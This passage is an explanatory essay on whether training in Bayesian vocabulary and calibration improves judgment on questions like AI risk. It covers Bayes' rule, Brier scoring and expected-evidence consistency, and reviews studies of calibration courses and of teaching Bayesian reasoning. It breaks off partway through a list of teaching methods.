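# Does training in Bayesian vocabulary improve judgment on questions like AI risk?

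## What Bayesian vocabulary is and how judgment is scored

In Bayesian reasoning, a person expresses their degree of belief in a claim as a probability and revises it by a fixed rule when evidence comes in. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman, and statisticians use it daily on data. People who argue about advanced AI have borrowed its language for questions with far less data. They state a "credence" (degree of belief) of 10% that AI will cause a catastrophe. They describe their "prior" (their credence before seeing new evidence) on some claim as low, and when a new model comes out they say they have "updated".

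Listeners have to decide how much weight to give Bayesian vocabulary. Some speakers have trained themselves to think and talk this way through courses, calibration games and years of reading. If that training makes their judgments more accurate, their numbers deserve more attention than a pundit's "serious risk". But if it mostly changes how the judgments sound, the numbers are misleading, because a legislator who hears "10%" from one witness and "a real possibility" from another will tend to assume that the first has worked out the figure.

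### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule itself is short, and shortest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability someone gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose someone's prior that an AI company has concealed a safety incident is 10%. Then a senior safety researcher resigns without explanation. They estimate that the chance of such a resignation was 60% if there was a concealed incident and 20% if there was none, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a posterior of 25%.

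Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) uses a medical example with the same likelihood ratio. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result raises the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. A patient who tests positive is therefore still more likely to be healthy than sick, which surprises people who look only at the 90%.

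The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes happen outside it. If five newspapers report the same resignation and our observer counts each story as fresh evidence with a ratio of 3, the probability climbs to 96% when it should have stopped at 25%. The starting probability and the ratio matter even more. They can come from counting patients in the medical case, but they were somebody's guesses in the resignation case. Two people who start at 0.1% and 50% and agree that the ratio is 3 will end at 0.3% and 75%, even though both applied the rule correctly. The rule keeps a person's beliefs consistent with one another but does not ensure that they are accurate.

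### How the words reached arguments about AI

Much of the vocabulary came into AI debates through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for over two decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In the late 2000s he wrote a series of essays on how to reason, later collected as *Rationality: A-Z*, which runs to more than a thousand pages. The essays became the core reading of LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. Readers picked up an ideal of conduct along with the terms. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), for instance, describes what "a true Bayesian" can and cannot do, a lesson as much about intellectual honesty as about probability.

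Holden Karnofsky gave a much shorter account for outsiders in *Bayesian Mindset* (2021). Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. By "Bayesian mindset" he means writing down one's best-guess probabilities and values and using them to help decide what to do. Where there are no statistics, he suggests estimating a probability by imagining a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. His example was whether fully self-driving cars would be on sale by 2030. He would not have paid $80 for that ticket or sold it for $20, so his probability was between 20% and 80%, with 50% as a tolerable starting point. He acknowledged that these figures were close to pure intuition.

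Karnofsky argues for stating probabilities anyway because other people can check them later. A person who says a bill "would be a disaster" can always claim to have been right, while a person who gives a 50% chance of a recession within two years builds up a record. Karnofsky is enthusiastic about the Bayesian mindset, but he also wrote that it has "little evidence behind it and a thin track record", and that there is a large gap between the theorems about ideal reasoners and the practice. He also raises a problem that bears directly on AI. People often give 1% or 10% to something that strikes them as nearly impossible because they don't trust themselves to go lower, which he calls "modesty probabilities". A 10% chance of human extinction would justify enormous effort to prevent it, but a listener can't tell from the number alone whether it reflects a year of study or little thought.

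### Four things called "Bayesian"

Karnofsky's essay has "Bayesian" in its title but little to do with Bayes' rule because, as he explains in a footnote, he had not seen many people use the rule explicitly on questions of this kind. The label "Bayesian" covers four activities, and a person can take up any one without the others.

- *The words.* Someone speaks of priors, credences and updates in ordinary argument. "I updated a lot on that" need not involve any number at all.
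- *The calculation.* Someone writes down a prior and the two likelihoods and multiplies, as in the resignation example.
- *Scored commitments.* Someone gives a probability to a claim with a deadline and a clear test, and somebody later marks it against what happened.
- *Wider forecasting habits.* Someone looks up how often similar things have happened before (the base rate), splits a hard question into easier ones, averages several people's estimates, hunts for reasons to be wrong, and revises often.

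Forecasters at the US Weather Bureau were making scored rain forecasts by 1950, and the paper describing the practice contains no Bayesian vocabulary. Superforecasters, whom researchers identified by their top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, are a more telling case. In *Book Review* (2016), a review of Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book about them, the blogger Scott Alexander noted that many have advanced training in mathematics but tend to say they don't explicitly use numbers while working out a forecast. They submit a number at the end for scoring, but seem to reach it mostly through habit and judgment.

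People easily credit one of these activities with the benefits of another. If an hour-long course that teaches people to look up base rates and average their guesses improves their scores, that supports teaching those techniques, but it is a poor reason to trust a stranger's judgment because they say "update".

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Testing whether training in Bayesian vocabulary improves judgment requires a way to score probabilities. A single forecast is very hard to score, since a 70% forecast allows for either outcome, but a large set of forecasts can be scored on calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they put at 70% turn out to be true. Resolution is how well a person's probabilities separate events that happen from those that don't.

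The usual score combines the two. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between each forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then averaging over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. Two versions are in use, and confusing them doubles or halves a forecaster's apparent score. Brier added up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, such as both rain and no rain, so his score runs from 0 to 2. Barbara Mellers and colleagues use that version in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), where a 75% forecast of something that then happens scores 0.125. Many other writers count only the event itself, which halves every score for yes-or-no questions and gives a range from 0 to 1. The examples below use the 0-to-1 version.

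Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the answer to 50 of them is yes. The first says 50% every time, so every gap between forecast and outcome is 0.5, and the score, which is the average squared gap, is 0.25. The second says 80% on half the questions and 20% on the other half, and leans the right way four times in five. Her squared gap is 0.04 when she leans the right way and 0.64 when she doesn't, so her score is 0.16. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, since yes was the answer to half of the questions the first put at 50%, and to 80% of those the second put at 80% and 20% of those she put at 20%. Their scores differ only because of resolution, since only the second forecaster distinguished questions where yes was more likely from those where it was less likely.

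A third forecaster sorts the questions exactly as well as the second but says 95% and 5%. His overconfidence worsens his score to about 0.18, which is still better than that of the perfectly calibrated person who always says 50%. A course that cured his overconfidence would improve his score to 0.16. A course that taught him to say 50% on everything would also leave him calibrated, but with a worse score than he started with. So a report that training improved calibration doesn't show that scores improved unless we also know what happened to resolution.

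Brier wanted a score that nobody could game. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%. No other forecast has a better expected score than the one the person believes. Brier wrote that a forecaster who states only certainties without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". He tried the method on six-hour rain forecasts at the Weather Bureau, and traced some of the early complaints to forecasters' disillusionment at learning how seldom they could predict rain with confidence.

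A score means little unless one knows how hard the questions were. Anyone can score close to 0 by forecasting dry weather in a desert. Brier gave an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, that scored 0.19 on his 0-to-2 scale. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecasts showed skill. Comparing people fairly requires giving them the same questions over the same period.

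Forecasts of rare events are harder to compare. If an event does not happen, a person who gave it 1% has a squared gap of 0.0001 and a person who gave it 0.1% has a squared gap of 0.000001. It takes a very large number of questions to tell two such forecasters apart. Disagreements about AI catastrophe often involve probabilities this small. They also concern a single event, and if that event is human extinction, nobody could score the forecasts after it happened.

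### What a consistent forecaster expects to believe later

There is one check on probabilities that does not have to wait for outcomes. Average the credences a person might hold after seeing some piece of evidence, weighting each by how likely the person thinks it is, and the result must equal the credence the person holds now. In symbols, for a claim H and possible evidence E:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

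If one outcome of a test would raise a belief, the other outcome must lower it. Someone whose estimate is 10% today and who sees an even chance of it rising to 18% must also see an even chance of it falling to 2%. If the alternative were staying at 10%, the average would be 14%, and the estimate should already be 14%. Statisticians and philosophers knew this long before Yudkowsky named it "conservation of expected evidence". He illustrated it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as a sign of guilt, but they also took a good life as a sign of guilt, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good.

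An analyst can follow this principle and still predict the likely direction of their next revision, though it is often misread as ruling that out. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) give an example in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*. An analyst gives equal probability to two hypotheses about a repeated trial, one that the chance of success is exactly one half and the other that it could be anything from 0 to 1. Five successes in a row raise the probability of the second hypothesis from 50% to 84%. The analyst now gives a sixth success a probability of about 80%, and it would raise the 84% to 90%. A failure, with a probability of about 20%, would lower it to 60%. The downward revision would be about four times as large as the upward one but is only a quarter as likely, so the expected change is zero.

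The misreading turns up in arguments about AI. The LessWrong post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes rationalists who see a person's credence in serious AI risk rise slowly over a long period and complain that the person should have noticed the trend and moved straight to where it was heading. The complaint is sometimes fair, but the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace in which a steady rise is reasonable. A person in a boat going down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile on, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. The passenger knows from the start that there will most likely be no sign and that the risk will then rise to 10%.

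The rule does limit how likely a large rise can be. Carlsmith points out that nobody should see more than a 50% chance that their credence will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. If someone at 1% saw a 20% chance of later being at 10%, the average of their expected future credences would be at least 2%, so their credence should already be higher than 1%. He asks readers to test themselves this way. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that a coming AI model will be alarmingly capable, and knows that seeing such a model would put their own probability of catastrophe at 50%. Then that probability should be at least 40% today, however calm they feel. Carlsmith suspects that many people, himself included, break the rule because distant dangers don't feel real to them.

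This consistency test can change what someone believes about AI, and it needs no track record. But a person who says 10% every year passes it whether or not 10% is a sensible figure. An outsider also cannot learn much from one person's rise from 10% to 18%, since a consistent person may have thought that rise as likely as not. A long series of rises, each after news the person had fully expected, is harder to reconcile with consistency.

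### Transfer, and what would count as evidence

Nearly all training in judgment uses questions with known or quickly known answers, because trainees need feedback. Its value for AI risk therefore depends on what psychologists call transfer, which is improvement on tasks or subjects other than those used in the training. Near transfer is improvement on closely similar tasks, as when practice on almanac questions about rivers and populations makes a person better at new almanac questions. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that differ in subject, form or time span, and it comes in degrees. Forecasting whether a government will fall within six months is some way from almanac questions. Estimating the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2070 is much further, because there is no agreed set of past cases to take a base rate from and no feedback for decades. Calibration may transfer better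 than resolution, because people who learn that they are usually too sure of themselves can apply that lesson to any subject, while sorting likely events from unlikely ones takes knowledge of the subject.

Good evidence that Bayesian training helps would start with randomly assigning volunteers to training or no training, as the Good Judgment Project did in its forecasting tournaments in the 2010s. People who choose to learn this vocabulary are probably more numerate and fonder of argument than average, and they might have forecast well without it, so comparing them with everyone else would not isolate the effect of the training. Researchers also need to score both groups' forecasts against what happened, because trainees may report that they think more clearly, or pass a quiz on Bayes' rule, and still forecast no better than before.

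The last requirement, that the gain show up on long-range questions without precedent, is the hardest to meet. A direct test would require training people now and scoring them decades later, on enough separate questions to tell skill from luck. Until someone has done that, researchers have to use substitutes, such as questions about AI that resolve within a year or two, or political questions that resolve within months. Better scores on those are evidence of better judgment about the chance of an AI catastrophe only to the extent that both kinds of question require the same skill.

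## Calibration courses, from students to intelligence analysts

Calibration training is the easiest kind of judgment training to test, because anyone can look up the answers to its questions. Trainees answer general-knowledge questions, state how confident they are in each answer, and see how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone who finds they are right only 65% of the time when they say they are 80% confident can start saying 65%.

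People in the communities where arguments about AI risk developed have practised calibration for years. *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR* describes a simple game that three people built in 2012 for the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a training webinar by Hubbard Decision Research, a consulting firm. The firm also sells an online course, which two Canadian defence researchers have tested on people who judge probabilities for a living.

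### A half-day course for intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, recruited 70 analysts from across the Canadian government. An intelligence organisation that already used the Hubbard course had asked for the study, and the government bought the licences at the normal price. Nearly three-quarters of the analysts had some background in statistics or probability, but none reported having taken the Hubbard course before.

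The course takes three to four hours and consists of six video modules interspersed with six tests totaling 200 questions. Half the questions are true/false, such as whether Mars is farther from Earth than Venus, and trainees give each answer a confidence between 50% and 100%. For the other half, trainees give a range, such as two years between which they are 90% sure Shakespeare was born. After each test, trainees see the right answers, how their score compares with the score their confidence implied, and how past trainees did.

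Between tests, trainees learn two techniques. The first is the equivalent bet. Suppose a trainee says she is 80% sure of an answer. She imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000, either betting that her answer is right or spinning a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If she would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her figure. If she would rather bet on her answer, she should raise it. She adjusts until she has no preference. A 90% range leaves a 5% chance of error on each side, so she tests each end separately against a wheel that pays out 95% of the time, and she moves that end instead of changing the percentage.

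The method is similar to Karnofsky's $100 ticket but uses a known chance of winning instead of a price. It helps people put a number on how sure they feel, but doesn't show whether they should feel that sure, so the course combines it with feedback.

The second technique is the premortem, from the psychologist Gary Klein. Trainees assume their answer is wrong, think of why it might be, and adjust it. Someone estimating the population of Toronto might realise they know very little about the city and widen their range.

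The analysts took one test about a week before the course and another a couple of days after it. Each test had 20 true/false questions and 20 that asked for a range, all on the populations of large cities. Kelly and Mandel had used an earlier group of volunteers to match the two sets of questions for difficulty and familiarity.

Judging from the averages and test statistics that Kelly and Mandel published, about 38% of the analysts' 90% ranges contained the true figure before the course, and about 74% did afterwards. The analysts were still overconfident, but by 16 percentage points instead of 52.

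On the true/false questions, by contrast, the analysts' calibration got worse. Before the course they got 80% right with an average confidence of about 70%, so they were underconfident by 10 points. Afterwards they got 76% right with an average confidence of about 62%, which widened the gap to 14 points. Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence on both kinds of question. They say it was lucky that they found underconfidence on the true/false questions, since testing only ranges would have made the course look highly effective and testing only true/false questions would have made it look harmful.

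### Lower confidence or better self-knowledge

The analysts lowered their confidence both where it had been too high and where it had been too low. If they had become better at sensing how much they knew, they should have raised it where it was too low. Their improvements in bias on the two tasks were also uncorrelated (−0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero), although people who gained most on one task should tend to gain most on the other, especially as both drew on the same knowledge of city populations. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly taught the analysts to be less confident.

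The course materials would probably give someone who was already underconfident more reasons to doubt themselves. Trainees hear several times that most people are overconfident, and they learn to begin with extremely wide ranges. In the premortem, they look for reasons to doubt an answer but never for reasons to trust it.

The way the ranges were scored is another reason for caution. Confidence is fixed at 90%, so the score depends only on how many ranges contain the truth, and anyone can raise it by widening every range. A range of one to forty million for Toronto would count as a hit despite being almost useless. Kelly and Mandel gave a correct narrow range no more credit than a correct wide one in their main measures. For the true/false questions, they compared average confidence with the share of right answers, which doesn't show whether the analysts were more confident in their right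 answers than in their wrong ones. The study therefore shows a real gain in calibration but is weak evidence about resolution.

Kelly and Mandel also had no untrained group for comparison. Some of the change might have come from taking a similar test twice, or from knowing that researchers were studying overconfidence. Repetition alone is unlikely to have doubled the share of ranges that contained the truth. The four-point increase in underconfidence is less certain, because a small difference between the two sets of questions could have produced it. The second test came too soon after the course to show whether the effect lasts.

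If the shift is real, it matters for these analysts' jobs. Mandel and Alan Barnes had earlier studied more than 2,000 Canadian intelligence forecasts and found them already underconfident. An analyst's forecast is more like a true/false question than a range, so a course that lowers confidence across the board could make the organisation's forecasts worse.

### Eleven sessions of feedback

Much longer training produced a similar pattern. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave volunteers 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After every session, the volunteers saw a graph of their own calibration and discussed it with a researcher for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, but nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff got the same result when they cut the training to three sessions. About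 a third of the volunteers seemed to need no training on some of the tasks.

The gains levelled off early, which looks more like people learning a single correction, such as "I am too sure of myself", than becoming better at weighing evidence. People can learn such a correction in one session, but skill at weighing evidence would probably keep growing with practice. The gains carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

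Some of the effect of training lasts. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 questions on populations, distances and historical dates to 15 of the trained volunteers, 12 untrained people, and eight people who had worked on calibration research, including themselves. The volunteers had finished their training between three months and a year earlier. Some had seen the same questions in training, but nobody had told them the answers. The untrained group got 68% right, with an average confidence of 74%. The trained group got 67% right, with an average confidence of 65%. The researchers got 75% right, with an average confidence of 68%, and all of them were underconfident because they knew the literature on overconfidence so well that they had overcorrected.

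The trained volunteers were also much more careful about claiming certainty. They said they were 100% sure of 10% of their answers and were wrong on 4% of those, while untrained people said they were 100% sure of 22% and were wrong on 15% of those. That change would be useful in any debate where people call something certain or impossible.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then split the questions into an easy half and a hard half. Everyone did better on the easy half, by about 24 points on average, and ideally their confidence would have risen by the same amount. Confidence rose only about 30% as much as accuracy for the trained volunteers, 37% as much for the untrained, and 60% as much for the calibration researchers. The difference between the trained and untrained volunteers was too small to mean anything with groups of this size. So the training had lowered people's confidence to about the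 right average for this test without making them better at noticing which questions were easy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggested that the trained group may have been lucky, because the test happened to be about as hard as the questions they had trained on.

Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) warned in *Categorical Confidence* that feedback might tempt people to lower their numbers mechanically, and that a person who learns on hard questions that they are overconfident might then become badly underconfident on easy ones. Kelly and Mandel's analysts showed much the same pattern.

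Fischhoff and his co-authors wanted to improve people's sense of what they know without hinting whether they should be more or less confident. They had 175 people sort 50 questions into piles by how sure they felt, and only then attach a probability to each pile. It made almost no difference. People were still overconfident by 11 to 14 points, and still wrong about a fifth of the time when they said they were certain. Fischhoff and his co-authors also mention that lectures on probabilities and common biases, without personal feedback, did not seem to work either. Seeing their own errors counted was the part of the training that changed people's answers. Someone who has picked up Bayesian vocabulary from essays has had something like those lectures, without the feedback.

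### Learning the subject

Learning more about the subject might improve resolution even if feedback on one's own confidence doesn't. Stone and Opel (2000) compared the two in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* and, unlike Kelly and Mandel, included an untrained group. They showed 84 students who knew little about art history 100 slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods, such as Renaissance rather than Medieval. They then randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group saw graphs of their own calibration and got a few minutes of advice. Another heard a half-hour lecture on art history. The third did an unrelated task. Afterwards everyone judged 100 new slides.

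Half the slides were hard ones, and on these the groups changed as follows (the Brier scores use the 0-to-1 version):

| Training | Correct answers | Overconfidence, in points | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on calibration | 56% to 58% | 18.8 to 10.6 | 0.293 to 0.259 |
| Art history lecture | 57% to 71% | 17.6 to 18.4 | 0.287 to 0.233 |
| Neither | 58% to 60% | 18.8 to 16.8 | 0.286 to 0.273 |

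Feedback on calibration reduced overconfidence but didn't change resolution, which the lecture improved. The lecture didn't reduce overconfidence. On the easy slides, it raised overconfidence from 4 points to 11 because the students' confidence grew faster than their knowledge.

Judged by Brier scores, the lecture helped more than calibration feedback. On the hard slides, all three groups started out worse than 0.25, the score anyone can get by always saying 50%. After training, only the students who had heard the lecture beat 0.25, while those who got calibration feedback were still slightly worse than that. The lecture group's improvement was also clearly larger than the untrained group's, but the improvement from calibration feedback was not large enough to rule out chance.

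Stone and Opel's study included an untrained group, which partly makes up for the lack of one in the study of analysts. On the hard slides, overconfidence fell by 8 points with feedback and by 2 without it, so taking a second test explains only a small part of the drop. On the easy slides, the students with feedback went from 4 points of overconfidence to 2 points of underconfidence, which resembles the analysts' overshoot. But the untrained students also moved in that direction, and the difference between the groups on those slides could have been due to chance.

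People who argue about AI have often had only one of the two kinds of training. A machine-learning researcher has had years of instruction in the subject, while a keen player of calibration games has had feedback on their probability estimates. Stone and Opel's evidence suggests that neither can assume they have learned what the other's training teaches.

### From general knowledge to petroleum engineering

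Courses like Hubbard's train people on trivia, on the assumption that they will apply the lesson to their own work. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues tested this in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (2019) with 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students in Australia. The students gave 80% ranges for 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. The researchers then sent 27 of them a document with graphs of their own overconfidence and advice on widening their ranges, and sent the other 27 nothing. Both groups then answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 on petroleum engineering, such as how many times stiffer a hard sandstone is than coal.

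The trained students' ranges contained the true answer 42% of the time before the feedback and 59% of the time afterwards on new general-knowledge questions. On the engineering questions the figure was 50%.

About half the gain may have transferred, since the trained students went from 42% to 50% and the untrained students' results suggested that the tests were equally hard. It is also possible that nothing transferred, because the untrained students did just as well on the engineering questions. Babadimas and colleagues do not choose between these readings, but they conclude that any transfer was well short of complete.

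The second reading is stronger, because an untrained group shows what would have happened without the training. But 72% of the untrained group had previously had some teaching on calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group. The researchers also moved two students who had received the feedback into the untrained group after they failed a quiz on it. If earlier teaching had already helped the untrained students with engineering questions, the comparison would understate the transfer from training. The groups were also so small that only a large effect would settle the question.

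The engineering questions had the same form as the trivia, and the students took them straight afterwards. Babadimas and colleagues suspect the students didn't recognise that the lesson applied to a new subject. Some people who train themselves notice something similar. *Takeaways from calibration training*, a post by someone who had practised with online tools, gives respectable results. Of the 63 claims the writer made with 80% confidence, 75% were correct, as were 56% of the 101 made with 60% confidence. But the writer felt less well calibrated whenever the type of question changed, and needed practice and feedback again.

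### Forecasts of games

Unlike forecasting questions, trivia questions already have answers. The experiments closest to real forecasting use sport, where results arrive within days. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions. Feedback on calibration improved their calibration, but feedback on resolution didn't improve anything, since a poor resolution score doesn't help a forecaster work out which team will win.

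In 2023 Stone and other colleagues published tests of automated calibration feedback. In one experiment people forecast baseball games, and in the other they judged whether players would go bust in modified blackjack. The trained people stated lower confidence than an untrained group, and in the blackjack experiment this made them better calibrated.

Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) reported a more encouraging result in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. In their tournament, 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American college football over 11 weeks. Using the more challenging version of their training app for less than half an hour modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The app used generic questions, so the benefit seems to have carried over to football. The comparison relied on matching students with similar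 characteristics, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the result only a proof of concept.

Larger tests of low-cost training have not all been as successful. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, gave people automated feedback from a formula that turns each stated probability into a score. Calibration did not improve in either of their two experiments, which had 610 and 871 participants.

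People who forecast regularly may also have little room to improve their calibration. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that thousands of forecasters in a three-year tournament were overconfident by only about 3%. Training and teamwork together cut this to 1%.

### Learning from an AI's probabilities

An experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) suggests that people can pick up a level of confidence without a course. In it, 300 online volunteers judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They first judged 100 images and saw the right answer each time. They then judged 100 more, and after each judgment they saw the prediction of an AI system that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged a new set with no help.

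The researchers showed three groups of volunteers the AI's predictions in different forms. One group saw the system's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy and were therefore mostly near 0% or 100%. The third saw only the predicted cell type. The volunteers themselves were right about 70% of the time, yet nearly half their answers were either 10% or lower, or 90% or higher.

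Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error (the average squared gap between stated probability and actual frequency, where 0 is perfect) fell from 0.063 to about 0.04, while the other two groups' barely changed. But their ability to tell the cells apart improved no more than the other groups' did. The researchers looked for signs that the volunteers had learned which cells deserved more doubt and found none. The volunteers had become more cautious about everything, which improved their calibration because they had started out far too certain.

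The volunteers still tended to go to extremes after seeing 100 images with the right answers, so seeing outcomes is not always enough to correct that habit. The experiment also raises a possibility that nobody has tested on AI risk. If people drift towards the level of confidence they see around them, members of a community where cautious probabilities are common may come to sound well calibrated without learning more about the subject.

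### What weather forecasters have that AI forecasters lack

Some professionals are very well calibrated. Kelly and Mandel name weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, and note that all of them get prompt feedback on their judgments. A forecaster who gives one rain probability a day has 365 outcomes to learn from after a year, all on nearly the same question. If it stays dry too often when the forecast is 80%, the forecaster will find out within months. Intelligence analysts rarely get this sort of feedback, and many get none.

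Weather forecasters also have good instruments and long records of past weather, so feedback isn't the only reason for their skill. But it does correct them on the same kind of question they will face tomorrow. A half-day course can't do that, so its value depends on whether lessons from trivia transfer to other questions.

Nobody estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 can learn that way. Questions about AI that resolve within months can provide some feedback, but they differ from the catastrophe question far more than trivia differs from petroleum engineering, and even that modest change of subject erased at least half of the students' gains.

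Even a long list of AI questions might not reveal much about a person's calibration. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that people who learn each outcome before making the next forecast should always expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect it on a set of similar questions only if they regard the questions as independent. Suppose someone gives 80% to each of twenty claims about AI in 2040, all of which will be true if progress continues at its present speed and false if it doesn't. Either all twenty will come true or none will, so the person can't be right 80% of the time, however sensible the 80% was. Many of the beliefs behind estimates of AI risk are correlated in this way.

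The training also works best when people know which way they tend to err. Kelly and Mandel advise organisations to find this out before buying a course. For the analysts, the direction of error depended on the form of the question. Nobody knows whether people's probability estimates for AI catastrophe are too extreme or not extreme enough, because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

A general lesson to be less confident moves every estimate on a yes-or-no question towards 50%, so it raises most people's estimates for a catastrophe that most consider unlikely. Suppose a course leads people to replace their odds with the square root of those odds. An estimate of 99% becomes 91%, 1% becomes 9%, and 0.1% becomes 3%. If estimates of AI risk did respond to training in this way, a sceptic who started at 1% could finish a calibration course with an estimate nine times higher without having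 learned anything about AI.

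## Lessons in Bayes' rule for students, managers and analysts

Feedback on calibration can show people that they are too sure of themselves, but not how much new evidence should change their confidence in a claim. They can work that out with Bayes' rule when they know the prior and how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. For decades, psychologists have given people these numbers, asked for the posterior, and tried to teach the many who get it wrong.

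### One medical problem in two formats

The best-known problem is about breast cancer screening. Among 40-year-old women who go for routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. If a woman's result is positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

The right answer is 7.8%. In 1982, David Eddy reported that 95 of 100 physicians who had tried the problem answered between 70% and 80%, according to Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. Eddy thought the physicians had confused the chance of a positive test if a woman has cancer, which is 80%, with the chance of cancer if she tests positive, which they had to find.

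Someone working in percentages needs four steps:

1. Multiply 1% by 80% to get the share of all women who have cancer and test positive, which is 0.8%.
2. Multiply 99% by 9.6% to get the share who don't have cancer but test positive anyway, which is about 9.5%.
3. Add the two to get the share who test positive, about 10.3%.
4. Divide 0.8 by 10.3.

The problem can also be stated in counts. Out of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and eight of those ten test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 103 women test positive and eight of them have cancer, which is 7.8% again.

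Psychologists call counts of this kind natural frequencies. They are easier to work with because they include the size of each group. The 80% and the 9.6% are shares of two groups, one 99 times as large as the other, and a reader who looks only at those percentages will miss the difference in size. The counts show that false alarms outnumber true ones because they come from 990 women rather than ten. The reader then needs only one addition and one division to find the answer.

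Changing the format can make a large difference. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer, who introduced natural frequencies to this research in the 1990s, gave 48 experienced physicians a similar problem about a screening test for colon cancer. Only one of the 24 who saw percentages came close to the right answer, while 16 of the 24 who saw counts found it.

Most people do worse than those physicians. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which about 4% of people solve such problems when given percentages and about 24% when given natural frequencies (counts). Kaplan and Du tried to reproduce this improvement with students in a statistics class, but changing the format made no difference.

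Researchers also disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and his allies argue that human minds evolved to learn from events met one at a time, so tallies suit them better than percentages, which are a recent invention. Their critics think that counts help only because they make it obvious which group is part of which, and that a good diagram could do the same. The critics' view is attractive to teachers because they can draw diagrams for problems stated in percentages.

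### Teaching people to convert percentages

Test results and forensic evidence usually arrive as percentages, so a doctor or judge who wants to use counts has to convert them. In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer tested whether people could learn to do this in one session of one to two hours. They taught some people to put the percentages into Bayes' formula and others to turn them into counts, using a grid or a tree. Mandel (2015) summarises the results in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*. Both groups improved a great deal straight away. The people who had learned to use counts did just as well at the last test, which came five weeks later in two of the experiments and three months later in another. The people who had learned the formula lost much of their gains.

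In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio found the same pattern among 113 students. This matters because Gigerenzer was testing his own idea. Some of Ruscio's students learned the formula, and others learned to use tables, grids or trees of counts. All the groups did equally well on new problems right after the lesson, but four weeks later the formula group solved fewer than the others.

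A newer and larger experiment complicates this picture. Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025), in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, randomly assigned 515 German students of medicine and law to one of four computer courses or to no course. The courses took about half an hour and all included a worked example and an exercise with feedback. They differed in what the students learned to write down:

- *Natural frequencies only.* Students turned the percentages into counts, without a diagram.
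- *Probability tree.* Students drew the branching diagram that German schools teach, with percentages on it.
- *Unit square.* Students divided a square into areas in proportion to the groups and added counts.
- *Double tree.* Students drew a tree that splits everyone by illness and then by test result, and added a second set of branches that gathers all the positive results together. They filled it with counts.

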